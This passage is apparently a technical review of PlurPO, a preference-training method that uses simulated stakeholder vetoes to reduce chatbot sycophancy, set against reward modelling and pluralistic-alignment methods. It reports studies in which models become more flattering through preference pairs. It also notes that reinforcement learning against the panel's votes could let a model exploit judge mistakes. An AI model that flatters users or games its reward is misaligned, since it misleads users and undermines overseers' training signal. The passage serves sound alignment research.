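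They suspect the prompts are the cause, since they had tuned them for Qwen3-8B and not for the other supervisors. This is plausible given what happened with Llama, but they did not test it.

Part of the explanation may be that the default version was already close to its targets on advice questions and harmful statements, so there was little left to gain. AITA left much more room for improvement, but GPT 5.5 did no better there.

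A more general limit is that the supervisor never writes anything the trained model learns from. If GPT 5.5 identifies a consideration that none of the ten drafts mentions, its votes can't teach that consideration to the trained model.

Stronger teachers don't reliably help even when they write the training text. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), models with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often taught reasoning less well than one with 32 billion. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a small model learned from a further-trained version of itself but gained little from a stronger teacher. One suggested reason is that students struggle to absorb unfamiliar patterns of reasoning. That can't explain the PlurPO result, because the supervisor in PlurPO supplies only verdicts.

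For a first attempt, the model's own frozen copy is the sensible supervisor because it costs less and did as well as any of the alternatives. Nobody has reported whether an outside supervisor would help a model like Llama, whose own panel rejects everything. The five checks would give an early answer with about a thousand short calls.

### What a run costs

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that PlurPO takes a lot of computation but give no total. Based on the published settings, each prompt needs about 10 drafts, 10 stance labels and 40 votes, or 60 model calls, so three rounds over 1,000 prompts need an estimated 180,000 calls. The extra round to counter role confusion adds 20,000, and listing stakeholders and rewriting posts adds perhaps another 10,000. Training a separate model for each of the four datasets brings the total to more than 800,000.

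Of these 180,000 calls, 30,000 produce full drafts, and the other 150,000 are labels and votes that need only a one-word answer. The calls cost little on a small model running on the developer's own hardware, but more with an outside supervisor. If each label or vote requires reading 800 tokens and the provider charges $5 per million tokens, both invented but realistic figures, the labels and votes cost $600, excluding any reasoning the supervisor does.

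Eight votes per prompt (one from each judge on each stance) can replace 40 only if the judges see the stance label and not the drafts, so the voting prompt needs checking first. The change would cut the total to about 84,000 calls.

### Reusing the pairs on a larger model

It is cheaper to train a different model on existing preference pairs than to run the simulation again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on the pairs that Qwen3-8B had produced over its three rounds. Although the larger model did no drafting or voting itself, it was less sycophantic on all four datasets than the original Qwen3-32B and every version of it that used a competing method. They have released the pairs, so another developer would only need to run the training.

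They don't compare this model with a 32B model that went through the whole procedure, so we don't know how much the shortcut loses. Studies of other tasks suggest that the loss depends on the model. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO, either on each model's own responses or on ready-made pairs from other models. After one round, Llama 3 gained 9.5 points on a general helpfulness benchmark from its own responses and 3.1 from the ready-made pairs. Zephyr gained 5.6 points from its own responses and 12.7 from the ready-made pairs. Phi-2 got slightly worse when trained on its own responses.

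Sun and colleagues attribute this to how far each model's preference training had progressed. Early in that training, a model benefits most from variety, and ready-made pairs are more varied. Later, it learns more from its own responses. By that account, developers who can afford the full procedure should normally use it on a finished chat model.

Moving preference pairs between model families may be riskier than moving them from one Qwen3 model to another. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points from pairs written by aya-3B, and often gained nothing. Training EuroLLM-9B on its own pairs worked much better.

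There is also good evidence that weak models can write useful pairs for stronger ones. A model can learn from the difference between two mediocre responses, even when imitating the better one would make it worse. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs written entirely by weaker models, and its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.5. When they trained it to imitate the preferred responses from the same pairs, its score fell to 56.1.

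PlurPO's loss does both, because its likelihood term trains the larger model to copy the smaller one's writing. A developer can't simply switch that term off, since much of the reduction in flattery seems to depend on it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report no IFEval scores for the 32B model, and those scores are the first ones to measure after reusing the pairs.

Another experiment by Geng and colleagues shows why the endorsement rate also needs measuring again. A small Llama model normally wrote about six bold headings per response. After they trained it to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two, it wrote 81. It had learned to write more headings rather than to write three. Similarly, pairs that favour slightly more criticism could make a new model far more critical than any draft in the data.

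### Pairs that carry sycophancy

Training on preference pairs can also make a model more sycophantic, even when no sycophancy is visible in the pairs. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish its training data. They asked it multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, objected to each answer, and measured how often it switched to a wrong one. For the 7B version, that rate rose from 12% to 32% during the DPO stage.

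In nearly half of the pairs from that stage, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. On the same test, Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that Qwen3-0.6B's responses became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

The text of the pairs gave no warning. An AI grader found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the preferred responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method rated most suspicious had little effect. Across 15 trained models, the result depended largely on who had written the responses. If s_C is the sycophancy rate of the model behind the preferred responses and s_R the rate of the model behind the rejected ones, then

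ln(s_C / s_R)

accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. For the original OLMo pairs this quantity is ln(22.5), or 3.1. With the labels swapped it is −3.1, and when one model writes both responses it is 0.

PlurPO normally falls into the last case because the same model writes both drafts in a pair, even when Qwen3-32B learns from the 8B model's pairs. The danger arises when a developer mixes writers. If a panel vetoes everything, as Llama's did, the developer might borrow a few passing drafts from a stronger model. The stronger model would then have written the preferred responses and the weaker one the rejected ones, as in the OLMo data. Blank and colleagues recommend using writers with similar levels of sycophancy, but using a single writer is simpler.

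The same mechanism might even help PlurPO. A model told to answer as the user's sister is in effect a less flattering writer than the same model with a plain prompt. If more of the preferred drafts come from the sister prompt, training could reduce flattery through differences that no reader would notice. A developer could investigate this by recording which instructions produced each preferred and rejected draft.

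The OLMo results come from factual questions and trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so they may not carry over to quarrels or to larger models. The test is still useful for a ported model because the user never argues back in PlurPO's own tests.

### Frontier models

No published experiment has used PlurPO to train a frontier model. The largest model trained on its pairs has 32 billion parameters, and GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 served only as supervisors. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the method could in principle work on frontier models, because the training signal comes from the model itself and should improve as the model does. The supervisor trials don't support the idea that better models cast more useful votes, though untuned prompts may have hidden a benefit.

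Isley and colleagues' comparison of users with strangers suggests that a leading model might also have less flattery to remove. If such a model behaves like Granite on ordinary advice questions, PlurPO training could leave it harsher than the people it is supposed to match.

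## Choosing between this method, single-rater learning and reward modelling

Single-rater preference learning is a choice about whose judgments a developer trains on, while reward modelling is a way of using judgments in training. The two usually go together, because most reward models learn from comparisons treated as if one person had made them. PlurPO changes whose judgments count and, like other variants of DPO, trains without a separate reward model.

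| | PlurPO | Single-rater learning with DPO | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose judgment counts | The user and three people affected, all simulated | The user, or an annotator in the user's place | Whoever made the comparisons, usually treated as one judge |
| What each judge answers | Is this response acceptable? | Which response is better? | Which response is better? |
| Data needed | Prompts, and a model that can play the judges | Prompts, pairs of responses and recorded choices | The same, with enough variety to score new responses |
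| What settles disagreement | The unanimity rule, before training | One implicit score, during training | One explicit score, before the chatbot trains |
| What a developer can inspect afterwards | The stakeholders, their vetoes and the resulting pairs | The pairs and the choices | The pairs, the choices and a score for any new response |

DPO drops the reward model but still gives each response a single score, its log-ratio. If half the raters like a blunt reply and half hate it, DPO and a reward model both have to fit one number to those mixed preferences. PlurPO's loss also fits one number, but only after the panel has settled its disagreement, and the developer can look up how the panel settled it.

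The difference in data matters most in practice. A company can collect millions of choices from its users, but it can't ask the flatmate a user is complaining about. PlurPO simulates the flatmate instead, so its records show who objected in the simulation, but not whether the real flatmate would have. After training, the supervisor can still vote on new responses, so it can serve as a slow substitute for a reward model.

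### What one score does to people who disagree

Pooling comparisons can fail even by the modest standard of pleasing people on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how badly. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A constant k multiplies the gap in utility, so a higher k means that people choose the response they like more with greater reliability. (The paper calls this constant β, but it has nothing to do with the β in PlurPO's loss.) The distortion of a training method is then

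distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained model

for the population on which the method does worst. A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 2 means that people could have been twice as well off on average.

Suppose 20% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. With k = 5, the minority chooses A over any rival 99% of the time and the majority chooses it 38% of the time. Overall, A wins about 50% of its comparisons, and its rivals split their comparisons with each other evenly. The data look almost as if everyone were indifferent between the responses, yet A has an average utility of 0.20 and each rival only 0.08. If there are many rivals, a method that has to guess will nearly always pick one of them instead of A.

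The information disappears because the logistic curve flattens. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the minority's choices only four times as far from 50% (49 points against 12). Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person makes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

when there are many possible responses. This limit is 1.08 at k = 1, 2.5 at k = 5 and 5.0 at k = 10.

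In this analysis, RLHF and DPO have the same distortion, which is worse than the limit. If the model can move freely away from its starting point, their distortion is at least roughly k when k is large, and at most the square of the limit, or 6.4 at k = 5. If the model has to stay close to a reference model, as it does in practice, the distortion can grow exponentially with k. It can be unbounded if the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently.

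The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the responses people compared and the ones the model can write. If nearly all comparisons involve a response C that the reference model almost never produces, the fitted scores for responses A and B depend mainly on how each does against C. A tiny minority that loves B can make B lose to C slightly less often than A does, even though A has a far higher average utility. Training can't move the model far enough from the reference model to write C, so it pushes the model towards B. A developer who reuses old comparisons to train a new model runs this kind of risk.

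Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) reaches the theoretical limit exactly. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons, without giving responses scores. This protects it from the mismatch, because the mixtures that must not beat it include the best one for the population.

These are worst cases, from populations constructed to produce them, and the bounds don't apply to PlurPO because it doesn't aim to maximise an average. But vetoes don't record the strength of a preference any better than comparisons do. If the people in the example vetoed everything they valued below 0.05, the minority would veto every rival and the majority would veto A. PlurPO would then learn no preference from the prompt, right or wrong.

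### Different answers, or other people affected

A model can reduce distortion by giving different users different answers. Chatbots with user accounts have some information about their users, which Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. If half of users value one response at 1 and another at 0, and the other half value them the opposite way, any fixed mixture of the two gives an average utility of 0.5, while a model that can tell the groups apart can give every user a utility of 1.

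The algorithm learns a single model that meets the theoretical limit for every listed group at once, even when the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite that the model is allowed to give them, the group's distortion approaches 1.

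Giving each person a different answer doesn't work for a quarrel. If a man asks whether to apologise to his sister, only the answer he gets affects what he does next, so the model can't satisfy them both by giving her a different one. Work on pluralism in AI therefore covers two problems. In the first, users want different answers to the same question, for example about coffee or politics. In the second, the answer to one user's question affects people who didn't ask it. PlurPO addresses the second problem, while most of the methods it might be compared with address the first.

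### When users want different answers

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces one reward model with several. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of models that prefer each response matches the share of people who do. If 70% of annotators prefer response A, a single reward model that picks A is off by 0.3, a squared error of 0.09. Ten equally weighted models, seven of which pick A, have no error. Halpern and colleagues train the models one after another, each on the error that the earlier ones leave, and then readjust the weights. On four datasets, two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single model of this kind, and the gains tapered off at around six. The method doesn't require information about who the annotators are, but several of them must judge each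 pair. After training one chatbot per reward model, a developer can show users several answers, let them choose a chatbot, or pick one at random according to the weights.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) introduces EM-DPO, which infers hidden types of annotator and trains a model for each. It alternates between estimating the probability that each annotator belongs to each type and training each type's model with DPO, weighting every annotator's choices by that probability. Suppose there are two equally common types. One type's model gives an annotator's two choices probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, and the other's gives them 0.4 and 0.5. The products are 0.56 and 0.20, so the probability that the annotator belongs to the first type is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.20), or 74%.

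If everyone must use the same chatbot, a further step combines the models by *min-max regret*. A type's regret is the reward it loses by using the shared model instead of its own. Training repeatedly gives more weight to the types with the most regret, so that none does very badly. On simulated answers based on opinion surveys from four countries, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO. Like PlurPO's veto, this rule protects whoever is worst off, but it measures their loss relative to their own model and can always pick a winner.

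Chidambaram and colleagues also show that one two-way choice per person is not enough to find the types. If half the population wants exactly the opposite of the other half, every comparison comes out at 50%, just as it would if nobody cared. In their simplified model, asking each person to choose among three responses is enough. In a test with two directly opposed personality types, EM-DPO predicted each type's choices with 58% accuracy when trained on three-way choices, compared with 52% for one type and 55% for the other when trained on two-way choices.

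*Population-proportional alignment* trains a model to give each response about as often as people have it as their favourite. Standard methods can produce a model that always gives the answer 51% of people prefer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using each response's worst head-to-head result as an upper limit on the share of people who like it best. If A gets only 60% against the response that does best against it, at most 60% of people can have A as their favourite, because those people would choose A in every comparison. The model then gives each response in proportion to its upper limit.

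Suppose 60% of people like A best, 25% like B best and 15% like C best. A's supporters prefer B to C, and everyone else puts A last. The ceilings are 60%, 40% and 15%. They add up to 115%, so they are scaled down to total 100%, and the model gives A 52% of the time, B 35% and C 13%. B gets more than 25% because comparisons don't fully reveal people's favourites.

Making recommendations more proportional makes them less popular overall. When Kim and colleagues recommended films using rankings from 1,297 people, their most proportional setting beat a randomly chosen film in 60% of comparisons, compared with 78% for RLHF. But RLHF never recommended some people's favourites, whereas the proportional method gave each favourite at least 49% of its fair share. An adjustable setting moves the result between these extremes. The gains over DPO were smaller when the researchers trained a language model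 on realistic prompts.

If a man asks a model about a quarrel with his sister, all three methods would represent the people who supplied the comparisons, and she isn't one of them. If 70% of raters preferred replies that sided with the narrator, a calibrated set of models, with one picked at random for each reply, would side with narrators about 70% of the time. Picking at random doesn't produce a compromise either, because a man who gets his sister's preferred answer one day and his own the next can act on his own.

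### When the answer affects someone else

MATRIX, a method from 2024, is a precursor of PlurPO's simulated panel. After drafting an answer, the model plays every character the answer might affect, along with a moderator who keeps the scene coherent. It then uses the simulated consequences to criticise and rewrite its draft. Developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers so that it doesn't have to run the simulation while talking to users.

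For the researcher who wants an AI to write conference reviews, a MATRIX scene might have the area chair notice the same odd phrase in two reviews and contact the user. MATRIX can then add this consequence to the answer even if no draft mentioned it, whereas a PlurPO judge would only accept or veto the draft's stance. But each extra event in the story gives the model another chance to invent something, and a vivid invention can sway the rewrite. PlurPO's votes are shorter and easier to count, and they give each person a separate say, while in MATRIX the model weighs the characters' fates itself when it rewrites the answer.

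Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses written principles instead of characters. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to principles such as avoiding harm, then trains on the rewrites. In a later stage, a model chooses which of two answers follows a principle better. Those choices, together with human choices about helpfulness, train a reward model, whose scores are then used to train the chatbot.

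Principles have an advantage when someone's objection deserves no weight. A rule that people may leave a violent partner applies whether or not the partner agrees, while PlurPO's simulated husband can veto advice that supports his wife in leaving. Outsiders can also read a list of principles and argue about it before training starts. With PlurPO, they would have to read thousands of votes to find out what standard the panel applied.

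Principles have the weakness of being general. "Consider other people's interests" doesn't include the fact that the flatmate has an exam tomorrow, whereas a judge playing the flatmate starts from the details in the prompt. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that existing AI constitutions have tended to put safety guardrails first and have not been enough to prevent social sycophancy. But they didn't train a model on principles written for quarrels or compare PlurPO with MATRIX, so nobody knows whether using four simulated people works better than using one well-written paragraph of principles.

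### PlurPO's place among kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to reflect disagreement. An *Overton* model covers the range of views that people reasonably hold. It is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable. A *steerable* model answers faithfully from whichever viewpoint it is told to take. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a particular population would. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses these categories to organise a survey of 70 works.

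A PlurPO model does none of these when it answers a user, but gives one response meant to be acceptable from several points of view. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating a broadly acceptable response as a representation of what people think and how many think it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid this mistake and say they aim to reduce sycophancy, not to represent a population. However, their test on advice questions is partly distributional, because it compares how often the model endorses the user with how often people do.

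Overton reinforcement learning, a 2026 approach, rewards a model for covering the different views people hold without repeating itself. This suits a question such as whether a city should have more car-free streets, where readers benefit from seeing the whole debate. It is less suitable when a user wants to hear that he was right to shout at his sister, because he can pick the one view he wants from the list.

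Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe PlurPO as a form of *jury pluralism*, a term they trace to Sorensen's roadmap and to jury learning. Gordon and colleagues developed jury learning in 2022 for tasks such as deciding whether an online comment is toxic. They train a model to predict how each annotator would label a comment. The developer then decides what kinds of people sit on the jury, and the system combines the jurors' predicted verdicts.

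PlurPO uses a panel, as jury learning does, but the supervisor picks the four judges, their judgements aren't based on any annotator's past verdicts, and one objection is enough to reject a draft. The judges also have an interest in the outcome, whereas jurors are supposed to be outsiders. A developer who wants an impartial verdict on who was right should prefer jury learning, provided there are enough labels from real people. PlurPO's panel instead judges whether the people involved could accept the advice.

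### Aligning a model with a group can change how it flatters

Representing more people doesn't necessarily make a model less sycophantic. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, trained four small models to give the most common survey answers of 13 American demographic groups, such as Democrats, women and people with low incomes. They then tested the models on factual questions and on Reddit conflicts where readers had blamed the poster. None of the prompts named a group, and the trained models weren't told to role-play one.

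Sycophancy rose on some measures and fell on others. Models trained with DPO on Democrats' answers validated the posters more, while those trained on Republicans' answers validated them less, by about the same amount. The increase appeared in three of the four models and the decrease in all four. But the Democrat-aligned models abandoned fewer correct answers when a user challenged them. When Zhao and colleagues averaged the seven measures into one score, 50% to 70% of the change across all the trained models disappeared.

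Some of the changes are not flattery, because a model that has learned a group's views on family duty may judge a family quarrel differently without deferring to the person describing it. The researchers also trained each version only once, so some of the differences between groups may be due to chance. Still, a developer who adapts a chatbot to its users' opinions should test for sycophancy again for each group, using several measures.

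In one of their comparisons, training on the preferred responses alone changed the models' social behaviour much more than DPO did with the same pairs. All 52 models trained this way hedged less, and nearly all accepted the user's account of the conflict more readily. PlurPO's likelihood term also trains the model to imitate preferred responses, so it could make a model more willing to criticise users but also more inclined to believe their version of events, and the endorsement rate would show only the improvement.

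### Using simulated acceptance as a reward

PlurPO's votes could also train a reward model, much as Constitutional AI trains one on a model's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report no such experiment, so we have to infer the gains and losses from how the methods work.

The main advantage of a reward model would be speed, since it needs one model call to judge a draft and the panel needs five. A developer could use it to score thousands of responses, watch for changes after each update, or pick the best of several drafts to show the user. The developer could also easily test it against votes held back from its training.

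A standard reward model trained on PlurPO's preference pairs would lose the veto's threshold, because its scores only compare responses. Training the model to predict whether a draft passes would keep the threshold. It would be better still to give the model a description of one judge at a time and train it to predict that judge's vote, which would also show who is likely to object.

The developer would then have to combine the predictions. Suppose each of four judges has an 80% chance of accepting the first draft, while the second draft is certain to satisfy three judges but has only a 30% chance with the fourth. Averaging favours the second draft, by 82.5% to 80%, even though the fourth judge will probably veto it. If the votes are independent, the first draft has a 41% chance of unanimous acceptance and the second has a 30% chance. Averaging would therefore bring back the trade-offs that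 the veto was supposed to prevent.

The other possibility is reinforcement learning with the votes themselves as the reward, for instance 1 if all four judges accept a response and 0 if anyone vetoes it. The model would then get feedback on its latest drafts after every small update, instead of training on a large batch three times. But several things could go wrong:

- Reinforcement learning normally uses responses to the plain prompt, which rarely challenge the user. Adding PlurPO's more varied drafts requires a correction, because the model wrote them under different instructions.
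- If every draft for a prompt gets 0, there is nothing to learn from, just as in PlurPO. Giving 0.75 for three acceptances out of four would help, but it would also reward the model for replies that one person vetoes.
- If the votes depend only on the stance, any response with an accepted stance earns the full reward, including a one-line scolding. Long training against such a reward would give the model no reason to keep the advice useful.

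Both approaches would also give the model more opportunity to exploit the supervisor's mistakes by finding wording that the judges wrongly accept. Reinforcement learning often runs for hundreds or thousands of updates, while PlurPO stops after three rounds.

A developer can test the idea without training a model. An existing model writes ten drafts for a new prompt, the panel votes on them, and the user sees one that every panel member accepted. If people don't find those replies better than ordinary ones, a reward model that imitates the panel is unlikely to help.

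### Which method fits which case

Single-rater learning is the better choice when the answer affects only the person asking. The user is the right judge of whether a summary is too long or an explanation of tax rules is clear, and a simulated partner would only add noise. Single-rater learning also works when raters broadly agree, because a single score then leaves out little disagreement.

A reward model is worth the extra work when a developer needs to score responses that don't exist yet, whether to choose among drafts or to compare new versions of a chatbot. The developer should still find out who made the comparisons used to train it, because users judging replies to their own complaints may well reward flattery.

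If users want different answers and the system can tell them apart, Brodkey and colleagues' approach suits groups known in advance, and EM-DPO suits groups that nobody has identified. If all the groups must share one chatbot, min-max regret is the natural choice. Calibrated or proportional methods make sense where variety is welcome, as in recommending films or writing stories. For political questions, a response that sets out the main views is usually better than one picked at random.

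Written principles are safer when the developer already knows the answer and doesn't want anyone's vote to change it. This applies to violence, stalking and threats of suicide, even when they come up in what looks like an ordinary request for relationship advice.

PlurPO suits personal advice that affects other people, when no rule settles the matter and nobody has recorded what those people think. Before using it, a developer should check that the model flatters more than people do before PlurPO training, and that the simulated panel accepts some drafts and vetoes others for sensible reasons.

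A public chatbot gets all these kinds of request, so its developer will probably need more than one method. Combining them is fairly easy because PlurPO's preference pairs have the same format as ordinary ones and can go into the same DPO run. A developer could use principles to remove prompts about abuse, PlurPO pairs for the remaining prompts about quarrels, and real users' choices for everything else. The model may learn to flatter again from the users' choices, so the developer needs to check the endorsement rate after the combined training as well as after PlurPO.
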